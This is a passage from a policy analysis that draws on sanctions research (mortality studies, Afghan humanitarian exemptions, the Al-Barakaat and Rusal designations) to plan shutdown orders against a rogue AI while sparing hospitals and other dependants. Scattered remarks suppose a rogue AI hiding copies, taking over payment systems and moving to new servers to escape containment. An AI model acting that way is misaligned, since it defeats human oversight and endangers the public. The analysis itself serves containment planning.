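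False survey answers are another risk, as Iraq's disputed data showed. The 95% interval around the death toll reflects only the uncertainty in the estimated effects and does not account for errors in the death rates.

#### The funder and the critics

The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank that campaigns against broad sanctions, funded the study. The paper states that CEPR had no direct role in the writing, but CEPR's co-director, Mark Weisbrot, is one of the three authors and helped to conceive the study. In the Los Angeles Times (2025), Weisbrot used the results to argue that sanctions can "deliver the deadly impact of war, even against civilians". In its press release, *New Study Estimates Over Half a Million People Die Each Year*, CEPR calls sanctions as lethal as military conflicts. Another author, Francisco Rodríguez, directs a non-profit called Oil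 for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in lawsuits involving that country.

These interests justify checking the work but not dismissing it. The researchers have published their data, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs had earlier estimated that sanctions killed more than 40,000 Venezuelans in 2017 and 2018. A Brookings paper objected that, without a proper comparison, nobody could separate the effect of the sanctions from the decline already under way. The 2025 study is much better in this respect because it compares sanctioned countries with similar unsanctioned ones. But its estimate is an average, so applying it to Venezuela or any other single country would be a mistake.

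Iran is an example of how life expectancy may be slow to reflect harm from sanctions. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (2026), Reza Majdzadeh, a health researcher at the University of Essex, notes that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed, despite some of the longest and broadest sanctions anywhere. Majdzadeh thinks that the health system and households absorbed much of the harm, and points to repeated problems with the supply and cost of medicines. Earlier sanctions on Iran raised the prices of some essential drugs by up to 300%, even though medicines were exempt, according to Philipps-Universität Marburg's *New Correspondence in The Lancet* (2025).

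The absence of a visible break is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 children in a country die before age five. A rise of 8.8% adds 1.3 deaths per 1,000, and because each child loses about 75 years of life, life expectancy falls by about a tenth of a year. Extra adult deaths would lower it somewhat further. The general improvement in health could easily hide a decline of that size spread over several years.

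### What happens when donors withdraw aid

Another study tests a narrower measure, the withholding of development aid, whose effect on health care is easier to trace. In *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019*, Gibson, Wise and colleagues (2025) looked at 67 low- and middle-income countries from which donors withheld aid, typically after a coup, a war or human rights abuses. Aid for health fell by about 17% on average. The researchers compared changes in death rates in these countries with those in countries that had kept their aid.

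Infant mortality rose by 3.1% and maternal mortality by 6.4%. The estimate for children under five was 3.6%, but its uncertainty interval includes zero. The maternal result was also no longer statistically significant when the comparison group was reweighted. The study's discussion section repeats the discredited figure of 500,000 dead Iraqi children as fact, although the calculations do not use it.

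After a coup in Madagascar in 2009, the EU and the United States suspended all aid except humanitarian aid. UNICEF estimated that the country's health budget shrank by 40% in the first year, and warned that health and nutrition services were getting steadily worse. A clinic that loses funding can use up its stocks, pay its staff late and put off repairs, so deaths may not rise until much later.

The timing of deaths in the wider study fits this. Among episodes that lasted at least five years, Gibson and colleagues found a clear rise in infant and maternal deaths only in the fourth and fifth years. A direct test of whether longer episodes do more harm was inconclusive for children. Gutmann and colleagues found that economic sanctions had a faster effect, which mostly became clear in the second year and then grew. Each further year of UN sanctions reduced men's life expectancy by another 0.31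 years, and each further year of US sanctions reduced it by 0.20 years. The studies disagree about when the harm starts, but all give some reason to think it accumulates.

### Using the results for AI containment

The studies are most relevant to containment measures that last for months or years. Gruetzemacher suggests that some restrictions might have to continue indefinitely in case hidden copies of the AI restart. A country with restricted networks and little access to new computers for years could lose trade and tax revenue much as a country under sanctions does, and care in its hospitals would gradually get worse. Officials who ordered such a restriction should expect deaths to rise the longer it lasted, and should have to justify each extension.

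Young children and older people would probably be at the greatest risk again, so maternity wards, children's hospitals and care homes deserve early attention. Children make up half the deaths in the 2025 study partly because many of the countries were poor and had high child mortality. In a rich country with few child deaths, however, most of the victims of a long restriction would probably be old.

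Officials also shouldn't wait for mortality statistics, because a national death rate may take a year or more to appear, while hospital staff can see supplies running out within weeks. Majdzadeh recommends tracking earlier signs such as medicines running out, delayed purchases and interrupted treatment (but has a stake in this, having been commissioned by the World Health Organization to develop a monitoring tool). Hospital records can show these signs. *Effect of economic sanctions on the quality of hospital management*, a study from Niger, links sanctions to shortages of treatment supplies and to more deaths among severely malnourished children, though it establishes only a correlation.

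None of these studies can show how many people a three-day shutdown would kill. If 80,000 people die in a region in a normal year, and a shutdown caused 3.6% of deaths, as in the estimate for unilateral sanctions, that would be 2,880 deaths a year, or about 24 in three days. That figure is worthless because sanctions kill slowly, by reducing imports and public budgets, while a power cut can stop a ventilator within hours. Three days of reduced imports might kill nobody, but three days without electricity might kill hundreds.

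Even a disaster of that size would be hard to see in annual data. If the shutdown killed 500 people, the region's deaths for the year would rise by about 0.6%, and a mild flu season could hide the increase. Estimating the harm from a short shutdown requires daily records of deaths during power cuts and other sudden failures.

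## Exemptions for aid: Afghanistan since 2021

Afghanistan provides better evidence of how exemptions work than the large comparisons of death rates, which count a country as either under sanctions or not and so can't show how much difference an exemption makes. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States and the UN Security Council issued several exemptions, and aid workers, traders and bankers have described what happened when they tried to use them. The exemptions made aid easier to deliver, but many banks kept refusing legal payments.

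### How sanctions on a few people reached a whole economy

The UN's Taliban sanctions named 135 people and five entities, and the United States had listed the Taliban as a terrorist group since 2002. Nobody had put an embargo on Afghanistan itself, as Moret (2023) points out in *Barriers to Afghanistan's critical private sector recovery*. When the Taliban became the government on 15 August 2021, they took over collecting customs duties, running the ministries and selling electricity, so a trader who paid duty on a shipment of wheat might be breaking the law. The designation had not changed, but it now affected anyone who had to deal with the state. An order against a rogue AI could similarly come to affect other people if the AI took over a payment system they used.

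Foreign aid, which had been worth about 40% of Afghanistan's GDP, stopped abruptly. The central bank lost access to more than $7 billion of reserves held abroad, and without them it could not manage the currency or support the banks. Many foreign banks also closed the correspondent accounts that Afghan banks used to make payments across borders. Without such an account, an Afghan bank cannot pay a flour mill in Kazakhstan. Sanctions did not bar Afghan banks from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, but most Afghan businesses could no longer use it because the correspondent banks had withdrawn.

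According to UN figures that Moret cites, the economy shrank by 20% between 2021 and 2022 and about 700,000 jobs disappeared. The share of households without enough to eat rose from 81% to 89%. Sanctions were only part of the cause. The US Treasury also blamed drought, the pandemic and the country's long dependence on aid. It had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but losing so much aid at once would have caused a severe recession under any government.

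### The American licences

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions. It usually grants exemptions through general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone who meets the terms can use without applying. OFAC issued the first two for Afghanistan on 24 September 2021, forty days after the Taliban took Kabul.

General License 14 allowed humanitarian work by the US government, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), UN bodies, development banks and the Red Cross. General License 15 covered food, medicine and medical devices, including spare parts and software updates for the devices. In December OFAC added licences for money that people send to their families, for official US and international business, and for a longer list of NGO work that included education and human rights (OFAC, *Provision of Humanitarian Assistance to Afghanistan and Support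 for the Afghan People*, 2022).

These licences left out much ordinary trade. A merchant importing cement, for example, had no obvious licence for paying customs duty. US policy had "impeded ordinary commerce" with Afghan government agencies, according to Reuters' *U.S. issues new general license on Afghanistan financial transactions* (2022).

OFAC's *General License No. 20*, issued on 25 February 2022, instead authorises all transactions involving Afghanistan or its governing institutions, with a few exceptions. Nobody may send money to the Taliban, the allied Haqqani Network, companies they own or listed officials, except to pay taxes and import duties or to pay for permits and public utilities. Luxury goods stay banned too. The licence also left the central bank's reserves frozen.

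OFAC's *Afghanistan-Related Sanctions*, a set of questions and answers, explains that a ministry headed by a listed person is generally not blocked itself. A charity may sign a contract with the ministry even if the listed minister has to sign on its behalf. If the minister asks for money personally, the charity must refuse.

### The three UN resolutions

An American licence could not lift UN sanctions. Security Council members debated for two months how to let aid through without giving the Taliban what one diplomat called a "windfall" (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2022). On 22 December 2021 they unanimously adopted Resolution 2615, which permits humanitarian assistance, other activities that support basic human needs, and the payments, goods and services these require. It has no list of approved providers. China had objected to a time limit in the draft, and the final text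 instead requires a review after one year.

Security Council members did not quite agree on what the exemption permitted. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2615 (2021), Enabling Provision of Humanitarian Aid* (2021) records the French delegate saying that it excluded development work. US guidance, which OFAC published the same day, counts non-commercial development projects for poor people among the activities that support basic needs. A bank's lawyer who read both would have had good reason to hesitate before approving a loan for irrigation pumps.

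A year later, Resolution 2664 created a similar exemption from all the asset freezes the Council had imposed, and from future ones unless the Council decides otherwise. It is narrower than Resolution 2615 in one respect, because it lists who may provide the aid (Konstandakis reproduces the full text in *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*). It also does not cover travel bans or arms embargoes. In HLS PILAC (2023), a guide for governments, lawyers at Harvard found the resulting obligations "notably complex", which could make them hard for bank staff to apply. Resolution 2615 stayed in force for the Taliban sanctions.

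The exemption at first applied to the sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida for only two years, because some states feared that terrorists would abuse it. Resolution 2761 removed the time limit in December 2024. The sponsors also added stronger wording about abuse, apparently as a compromise, according to Security Council Report (2024), an independent publication that follows the Council. Previously, providers had to make reasonable efforts to "minimize" any benefit to listed groups. The sponsors' draft, UN Security Council's *Switzerland and United States of America* (2024), changed this to "eliminate or in any event minimize".

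| Exemption | Who may use it | What it allows | What users must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| General License 20 (February 2022) | Anyone under US law; OFAC assures foreign firms and banks that they may do the same | Nearly all dealings with Afghanistan, with a short list of exceptions | Nothing, under the licence itself |
| Resolution 2615 (December 2021) | Any provider | Aid and basic needs in Afghanistan | Information for the UN's relief coordinator within 60 days of giving aid; the coordinator briefs the Council every six months |
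| Resolution 2664 (December 2022) | UN bodies, international organisations, the Red Cross and similar bodies, NGOs in UN aid plans, and their partners | Aid and basic needs under any UN asset freeze | Information within 60 days of a request from the coordinator, who briefs each sanctions committee every year |
| Resolution 2761 (December 2024) | As in 2664 | Continues 2664 for the Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions | As in 2664 |

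### Whether the money got through

Moret interviewed 25 traders, bankers and development workers between July and September 2022, when General License 20 had been in force for at least four months. Nearly everything they wanted to do was legal by then, yet most were still struggling to pay for it. Some firms waited up to three months for a bank to complete its checks, and suppliers held back containers of food until payment arrived. An executive of an Afghan farming company had shown the exemptions to banks in Central Asia and found that "this seems to scare them off", since a list of exemptions also alerts nervous bankers to the sanctions.

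Many firms turned to hawala, an informal network of brokers who pay out money on each other's behalf. It became more expensive after 2021, and most suppliers in Europe and North America don't accept it.

Sanctions on Russia made it even harder to pay for food imports into Afghanistan. In April 2022 the United States sanctioned Transkapitalbank, a Russian bank that handled payments for much of the food coming into Afghanistan from its northern neighbours. OFAC issued a special licence to keep the Afghan payments flowing, but an Afghan banker reported that companies in Kazakhstan had lost access to Russian banks they used for this trade, and that some transfers had never gone through.

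The evidence on aid organisations is more encouraging. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, credits Resolution 2615 with enabling a Red Cross programme that supported 33 Afghan hospitals serving 26 million people. In Yemen, one organisation got its blocked payments released by explaining the exemptions to the bank's head of compliance. Banks investigated the Norwegian Refugee Council's payments 40% less often in the months after Resolution 2664.

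That improvement did not last. By November 2023 the same organisation reported that "de-risking", the banking industry's term for avoiding customers who might bring trouble, had risen by 300%. Debarre gives no underlying counts, so we cannot tell whether banks ended up more cautious than before the resolution, though the 300% rise suggests they did. Debarre still expects the benefits to grow as banks get used to the rules. That could take a long time. One organisation said that an exemption the UN adopted for Somalia in 2010 had only recently begun to change people's behaviour.

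Debarre's paper relies mostly on interviews with the people the exemption was meant to help, and the Irish government, which had led the negotiations with the United States, funded it. The more sceptical evidence also comes from an interested party, the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group for non-profits. It surveyed 20 non-profits and 11 financial institutions and funders in late 2025, and its *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force* finds that US bank examiners still treated parts of the charity sector as inherently risky, although the official guidance had changed. The sample is tiny and covers American charities in general, but the complaint is much the same as the one Moret heard from Afghan traders.

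None of these sources measures whether the exemptions reduced hunger or deaths. Hunger rose in the first year, but it might have risen further without the exemptions. An exemption only removes a legal obstacle, so it could not replace the lost aid or unfreeze the reserves. Moret reports that free food from aid agencies may also have taken customers from small Afghan shops.

### Why a bank refuses a lawful payment

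Some overcompliance comes from ignorance of the law. Moret found that many firms in the region believed the whole of Afghanistan was under sanctions. But a bank that understands the rules may still refuse a payment because it isn't worth the trouble. One European bank needed 40 to 50 staff to process a single transfer to Afghanistan. The Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason for de-risking, ahead of worries about reputation or unclear rules.

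The bank's calculation is roughly this:

expected profit = fee − cost of checks − (chance of a violation × penalty)

Suppose a bank charges $50 for a transfer and spends $30 checking it. The money has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a listed person, which would bring a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so the bank loses $80 on average, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 such transfers are lawful. More careful checks might cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 but cost $200. The table compares these choices with the outcome if the law protects banks that make honest mistakes. All the numbers are invented.

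| Situation | Fee | Checks | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks | $50 | $30 | $100 | −$80 |
| Careful checks | $50 | $200 | $10 | −$160 |
| Ordinary checks, honest mistakes protected | $50 | $30 | $0 | +$20 |
| Honest mistakes protected, but examiners still expect careful checks | $50 | $200 | $0 | −$150 |

The bank's calculation leaves out the clinic waiting for its medicine, because the bank is unaffected by whether the medicine arrives. A payment may also pass through several banks, each of which can stop it. If three banks each independently accept four out of five such payments, only about half arrive.

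US sanctions law makes the third row hard to reach, because it holds banks liable even for violations they didn't know about. OFAC's *Are financial institutions permitted to provide banking services* (2022) softens this a little by allowing a bank to rely on the information it would normally have about a customer, unless it knows or has reason to know that a payment falls outside the licence. This assurance covers licences for official business, NGO work, and food and medicine for personal use. It doesn't mention General License 20, so a commercial wheat importer's bank has less assurance than the bank of a charity giving the same wheat away.

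Debarre suggests going further, with "letters of comfort" promising banks that the government will not pursue them for agreed activities, and perhaps payments to banks that keep a humanitarian channel open. Payments are worth considering because legal protection doesn't cover the cost of the checks. If examiners still expect thorough checks, as in the last row, a bank with only legal protection will keep refusing.

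Donors and charities also overcomply. Some donors wrote stricter conditions into their grants than the law required, and some charities stayed away from whole areas because a listed group controlled them.

### Diversion and the controls against it

Officials who write exemptions worry that the target will take the benefit, as Saddam Hussein's government did with Oil-for-Food. Debarre distinguishes diversion, in which someone steals aid or a sham charity collects it, from the incidental benefits that a listed group gets from normal operations, such as taxes and fees. General License 20 openly permits incidental benefits. For example, an aid agency in Kabul has to buy electricity from a power company that the Taliban run.

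The controls are fairly light. Providers must make reasonable efforts to limit the benefit to listed people, which in practice means vetting partners and tracking supplies. The relief coordinator reports what providers disclose, and UN sanctions committees and their experts are supposed to watch for abuse. Unlike in Iraq, individual contracts don't need advance approval, so a committee can't delay goods such as water pumps for months.

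Debarre found no reported evidence that Resolution 2664 had led to diversion or to a significant rise in incidental benefits. In December 2024 the US delegate told the Council that Washington had seen "no concrete evidence of significant aid diversion" to sanctioned groups, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024). These statements concern what the exemption changed, and aid may have gone missing both before and after it. They are also weaker evidence because the United States had co-written the resolution and aid agencies have reasons to keep quiet about losses. Agencies that report theft could lose funding or access, and before 2022 the sector's attitude to incidental benefits was, in Debarre's words, "don't ask, don't tell".

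India abstained on Resolution 2664 because of this risk. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze* (2022), its delegate said there were proven cases of terrorist groups posing as charities to raise money and recruit fighters, but did not name any. Resolution 2761 also mentions reported cases of front organisations. The exemption never covered sham charities, so these cases are a stronger argument for better vetting, and perhaps for the list of approved providers in Resolution 2664, than for abolishing the exemption.

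### What a shutdown order could borrow

The Afghan exemptions came late. A licence covering ordinary trade came six months after the fall of Kabul, and by then foreign banks had already left. The US government seems to have learned from this. In January 2024 it announced new sanctions on the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, but delayed them for thirty days so that it could prepare exemptions and talk to shippers, banks and aid groups. Officials facing a rogue AI probably could not wait thirty days, so they would need to have the exemptions ready beforehand. Resolution 2664 is a useful model because it applies automatically to asset freezes that the Council imposes in the future.

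Defining an exemption by activity probably also helps. A list of approved organisations is easier to check, but it leaves out others who do the same work. In a network shutdown, a list of hospitals might omit the small software company that stores their patient records. An order that protected "patient records and emergency calls" would cover the company too. An order can also combine the two methods, defining the exemption by activity and listing known providers so that they can quickly prove they qualify.

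A vague order would leave cloud and network operators to decide what to cut off. No study has tested how they would behave, but the banks' example suggests they would cut off too much. Suppose officials order a cloud company to disconnect a rogue AI and "any account that may be assisting it", with a penalty of $20 million a day, the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act. A clinic pays the company $500 a month. If the company sees a 1 in 40,000 chance that the clinic's account is helping the AI, the expected penalty for leaving it connected for one day equals the clinic's monthly bill. The company would also have only minutes to decide, while a bank can take weeks.

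Cloud companies have stronger reasons than banks to keep their customers. Afghanistan was a tiny market that a European bank could leave with little loss, whereas a cloud company that disconnected its hospital customers would damage its main business and might face lawsuits. Large, well-known customers would therefore probably stay connected, and small, new or unusual accounts would be most at risk, such as a rural clinic that had just moved to the service.

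The order could make it less risky for the company to keep the clinic connected. It could name the accounts or addresses to cut, and promise not to punish a company that kept an exempt service running if it had no reason to suspect that service. That promise would need limits, because an AI might pose as an exempt customer. The order could also penalise needless disconnections, which the Kill Switch Act would not do.

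## Blacklisting a company that people depend on: Al-Barakaat in Somalia, 2001

An order against one company can look narrow even when much of a country relies on that company. On 7 November 2001, eight weeks after the September 11 attacks, the United States blacklisted Al-Barakaat, Somalia's largest money-transfer company and telecoms provider. Many Somali families stopped receiving money from relatives abroad, and the country lost its only internet provider and much of its international telephone service. American investigators later examined the company's records and found no direct evidence that it had funded terrorism.

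### How Somalia came to depend on Al-Barakaat

Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and ten years later the country still had no central bank or banking system. Al-Barakaat had more than 180 offices in 40 countries, and even the United Nations relied mainly on it to send money for relief work, according to the 9/11 Commission staff's *Al-Barakaat Case Study*. To send $100 to her mother in Somalia, a woman in Minneapolis would pay a local agent, who would message an office near her mother, and that office would hand over the money. The agent would later wire many customers' money in one payment to the company's account in the United Arab Emirates.

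The system therefore needed working communications as well as cash, and Al-Barakaat supplied both. CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2001* reports that the company had 45,000 telephone and internet subscribers and was Somalia's largest employer. It also owned part of the country's only internet provider, a joint venture with two other telecoms companies, according to InternetNews' *Last African Country Somalia Wires to the Web*.

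Estimates of the money that Somalis abroad sent home ranged from $200 million to $1 billion a year. *Counting the cost*, by Cindy Horst and Nick Van Hear in Forced Migration Review, puts international aid to Somalia in 2000 at about $60 million, less than a third of the lowest estimate.

### How the cut-off spread

Federal agents entered eight Al-Barakaat offices in five American cities, and the United Arab Emirates blocked the company's central accounts. In Minneapolis, agents seized the records and equipment of Abdullahi Farah, who earned about $1,200 a month from his transfer business. The government froze about $298,000 that his customers had given him to send. Most of them didn't believe him when he told them, because they couldn't imagine the US government doing that.

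The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Alert 2001-14* (2001) shows that the American list also named several of the group's telecoms companies. AT&T and British Telecom, which jointly ran the gateway connecting Al-Barakaat's telephones to the rest of the world, cut off the connection. The internet provider also lost its gateway and closed. By 23 November Somalis had no internet access and could make few international calls, according to BBC News' *US shuts down Somalia internet* (2001). The phone companies were cutting off firms that the government had named, so this was not the kind of overcompliance that Afghan traders met at foreign banks. A licence for telephone service might have kept the lines open.

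The loss of the phone lines also hurt rival money-transfer companies that nobody had accused of anything. MERIP's *Financing Terrorism or Survival* (2002) names Dahabshiil and Amal, the other two large companies, among those affected.

UN officials estimated that remittances had fallen by half, VOA reported. The estimate is hard to check. *Somalia Country Study* (Lindley, 2005) cites research from the late 1990s that put Al-Barakaat's transfers at $100 million, apparently per year. If Somalis received only $200 million a year in total, closing the company alone could have halved the flow. If they received $500 million, its rivals must also have lost nearly two-fifths of their business for the total to halve. That is possible, since many of them used its network, but the UN had only a few weeks of evidence.

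### Hardship, then recovery

On 3 December the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, Randolph Kent, warned that the country was on the verge of total economic collapse. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing on Situation in Somalia* (2001), he cited a severe drought, the Gulf states' ban on Somali livestock for fear of Rift Valley fever, and the Somali shilling's loss of about two-thirds of its value against the dollar in a year, along with Al-Barakaat's closure. Kent acknowledged that critics accused him of extrapolating from six to eight weeks.

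Some of the people affected were Somali refugees in the Dadaab camps in Kenya, where, according to Horst and Van Hear, a fortnight's ration lasted about ten days. Only 10–15% of the refugees received money from abroad, but they shared it with others and spent it in camp shops. In February 2002 the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation in Somalia* (2002) still forecast lower household incomes because remittances had fallen, and proposed public works to create jobs. Nobody seems to have counted deaths, and the drought at the time would have made it hard to tell which ones the closure had caused.

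The collapse that Kent feared did not happen. Lindley finds real disruption and hardship, but also that other companies filled the gap in the medium term. By April 2002 Dahabshiil had become the main money-transfer company, according to Arab News' *Somalia roundup*. That month the American bank Wells Fargo decided to close Dahabshiil's account but then postponed doing so. Somali money-transfer companies still face this risk. The Inter-American Dialogue (2024) reports that in recent years US banks have closed their accounts at nearly twice the rate for Latin American ones.

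Replacing the internet provider may have taken longer. The Standard's *We are ready* (2012) dates the next large provider to 2003. One of that provider's founders, NationLink, had been a partner in the one that closed. It is unclear when ordinary Somalis got back online.

The US government believed that Al-Barakaat was funding al-Qaeda and a Somali Islamist group, Al-Itihaad al-Islamiya. Before the US blacklisted the company, the CIA expected the Somali group to switch easily to other financial channels. Early intelligence suggested that the closure put the group under some pressure but that it soon found other ways to raise and move money. Al-Barakaat moved to new offices and changed its name. The 9/11 Commission's staff found no evidence that closing the network had hurt al-Qaeda financially.

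A cut-off achieves little if the target can find a substitute sooner than the public can. A rogue AI that loses its account with one hosting company might start again within minutes on another company's servers, if it already has access to them, while a clinic that loses the same host might need weeks to move its patient records.

### The evidence against the company

The Treasury preliminarily approved the designation based on a one-page memo. The White House and the Treasury wanted a major designation every four weeks to show the world that they were serious about terrorist money. Investigators already looking into Al-Barakaat asked for another 60 or 90 days. OFAC's analysts also wanted more time, but their managers refused. The analysts did not know that they had only about half of the relevant intelligence.

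They also needed very little evidence against each branch. If the parent company was involved in terrorist financing, OFAC could close every office that belonged to it. The analysts identified those offices from a seized telephone list and a commercial business directory. Farah was listed as a supporter of terrorism this way, without anyone having to show that he had supported it.

The investigators who asked for a delay were already studying Al-Barakaat in secret and could have continued without warning it. One reason to move fast was that a target with warning can move its money. In 1999 the Security Council gave the Taliban thirty days' warning of an asset freeze, and the Taliban and al-Qaeda used the time to move money out of British and German banks.

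American agents properly investigated the company only after it was closed. They went to the United Arab Emirates twice, interviewed 23 people on the second trip, and reviewed about two million pages of records, though they had no time for a full audit. They could not confirm that Osama bin Laden had invested in the company or that it had diverted money to terrorists. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill had estimated that terrorists received $25 million a year skimmed from its business, but the agents found that the whole company made a profit of only about $700,000 a year.

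The agents did find odd cash payments through a charity official's account, and Al-Barakaat's founder, Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale, could not adequately explain them. OFAC's analysts insist that their intelligence was solid and that the FBI misunderstood the case, but intelligence agencies later dropped the sources for much of the reporting on al-Qaeda because they suspected fabrication. The criminal investigation in Minneapolis produced one charge, against a customer, for low-level welfare fraud. The company has not been proven innocent, but the evidence was much too weak for a measure that affected a whole country.

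### Getting off the list

When the listed people tried to clear their names, neither OFAC nor the UN had a procedure for removing anyone from its list. Farah and another Minneapolis agent, Garad Nor, hired a lawyer whose calls to OFAC went unanswered for months. Nor was worse off because OFAC had listed him personally, which made it illegal for anyone in the United States to do business with him. His lawyer said he "couldn't buy a cup of coffee". He waited about five months for a licence that allowed him enough money to live on, and got it only after suing the government.

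Other governments were also becoming uneasy. Three Swedish citizens of Somali origin petitioned for removal in January 2002, and Sweden wanted the Security Council to require the standard of evidence used in criminal trials. The United States lobbied hard against that proposal, which could have removed most of the names on the UN list. It then created a removal process to prevent more drastic changes. OFAC's analysts now had to show that each person had helped fund terrorism, but they had no evidence of this. On 27 August 2002, OFAC removed the American agents and two of the three Swedes from its list. Farah and Nor got their money back after signing statements that they had no remaining ties to Al-Barakaat.

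The main group of companies stayed on the US blacklist far longer, until February 2020, nearly nine years after the UN had removed it from its own list, according to the Daily Nation's *US lifts sanctions on Somalia firm accused of funding terrorism* (2020).

#### The Kadi judgment

EU regulations applied the UN list in Europe. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, and the Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in Spånga in Sweden, were both affected and challenged the regulations in court. They lost at first, but on 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled in their favour.

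The court held that the EU had violated their right to be heard. The regulation did not guarantee Kadi a chance to put his case to the authorities (Statewatch, 2012). The EU could not excuse this by pointing to the Security Council, because fundamental rights under EU law take priority even over duties under a UN resolution, according to the abstract of *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P* (2009), a law-journal article on the judgment.

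The judges did not decide whether either of them had supported terrorism. They accepted that the freezes might still prove justified and gave the EU three months to correct the faults. Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reported that the EU had to give its reasons before the regulation lapsed.

The judgment came almost seven years after the raids, too late to help anyone who needed money in the winter of 2001. It also concerned the rights of people on the list, not those of customers whose transfers were stuck. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out customers too, since only the company could ask for a review.

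### Rusal: a company too important to cut off

On 6 April 2018 OFAC blacklisted the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. The price of aluminium soared. According to a US Treasury document, Rusal's subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have had to close if OFAC had not granted them licences.

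Within 17 days OFAC had given customers more time to wind down their business with Rusal. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, cited the "impact on our partners and allies", according to Steptoe's *OFAC Issues General License Extending Wind-Down Period for RUSAL Dealings* (2018). OFAC also stopped requiring Americans to put payments for Rusal into blocked accounts. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2018), OFAC said it would remove the company from the list only if Deripaska sold part of his stake and gave up control.

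OFAC then repeatedly extended the deadline, from 23 October to 12 November and then to 12 December, according to AlCircle's *U.S Treasury further extends wind-down period for Rusal to December 12* (2018), and later to 7 and 28 January 2019. A factory that bought its metal from Rusal could keep operating, but by the autumn it could often be sure of its supply for only a few weeks.

In January 2019 OFAC removed Rusal and two related companies from the list, but not Deripaska. The table compares Rusal's time on the list with that of Farah's agency.

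| | Farah's agency | Rusal |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 7 November 2001 | 6 April 2018 |
| Business while listed | Closed | Continued under licences |
| Condition for removal | A signed statement that Farah had cut all ties with Al-Barakaat | Deripaska's stake below 50%, new boards, continuing audits |
| Removed | 27 August 2002 | 27 January 2019 |
| Time on the list | 293 days | 296 days |

Rusal and Farah were on the list for almost the same time, but licences kept Rusal's plants open while Farah's office stayed shut. This may be partly because OFAC had seventeen more years of experience by 2018. Influence probably mattered too. *Rusal shares soar, aluminum falls as U.S. lifts sanctions* (Zengerle and Ivanova, 2019) reports that Rusal's removal from the list followed almost ten months of lobbying in Washington. Somali families had no comparable way to press their case.

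The sanctions got Deripaska to give up majority ownership, but they were also costly for the company's other shareholders. Rusal lost more than half of its $9.2 billion market value, according to Mining Weekly's *Trump lifts Rusal, EN+ sanctions as Glencore shuffles stake*. Many Democrats in Congress thought the government had settled for too little and wanted to keep the sanctions. If officials discover only after a designation that enforcing it would do too much harm, the target can negotiate from a strong position.

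### How often targeted sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and officials (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho 2012, *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions*), assessed how well UN targeted sanctions worked. It separated three purposes: coercing a target to change its behaviour, constraining what it can do, and signalling disapproval. *How and When Do Sanctions Work* (Biersteker and van Bergeijk) reports that sanctions succeeded in coercing 10% of the time, and in constraining or signalling 27% of the time. These rates depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as success, and governments nearly always use sanctions alongside other tools such as negotiation or force.

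Containing a rogue AI mainly means constraining it, so the 27% figure is the closer comparison. We can't use it to predict how often containment would work, because switching off a server is very different from freezing a warlord's bank account. But it is a reason not to assume that a measure will work just because it is well targeted.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk also draw on a database of almost 200 sanctions cases of all kinds. About a third succeeded, but almost half did when trade with the country imposing the sanctions was worth more than 10% of the target's GDP. It is hard to make sanctions both effective and harmless, because the close economic ties that give a government leverage also leave more ordinary people exposed.

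About 40% of the successes came in the first year, while more than 60% of the failures lasted over three years. This is partly because governments lift sanctions that have worked. But targets also adapt, for example by finding new suppliers, so keeping a restriction in place for years may harm the public more and more while achieving less and less.

A government can also protect the companies it cares about most. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, in *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), compared Russian companies under Western sanctions with similar companies that were not sanctioned. The sanctioned companies did worse, but those the Russian state considered strategic held up better than the others, which suggests the state was shielding them. Russian taxpayers presumably paid part of the cost of that protection.

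Mirko Draca and colleagues, in *On Target?* (2023), used share prices to find out who bore the cost of sanctions on Iran. When talks on lifting the sanctions made progress, shares in companies tied to two powerful elite organisations rose especially sharply. Investors evidently thought the sanctions had been hurting those companies. Shares in unconnected companies also rose, so the sanctions had harmed others besides the elite.

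### Mapping dependence before an order

Officials could have learned much about Al-Barakaat's importance before they closed it. The UN used the company to move its own relief money and had staff in Somalia who could have described what else the company handled. Rival companies could have told officials whose phone lines they used. OFAC could locate Al-Barakaat's offices from its telephone list and business directory, but it could not learn from them who depended on the company.

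A useful map would have to cover indirect users too. Suppose a rogue AI is running on the servers of a small hosting company with 300 customers. Shutting the company down could harm many people beyond those customers, because one customer supplies the login system for 40 clinics and another routes a city's ambulance calls. Neither the clinics nor the ambulance service would appear on the hosting company's customer list, so officials would have to ask each customer who relies on its services.

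The map should also record how long each user would need to switch to an alternative. If the clinics could switch in a day but the ambulance service needed a month, officials might close most of the company immediately and keep the ambulance system running under guard. They would need to gather this information before a crisis, because asking around during one would take too long and might alert the AI. Biersteker and van Bergeijk similarly recommend contingency planning so that sanctions can take a target by surprise.

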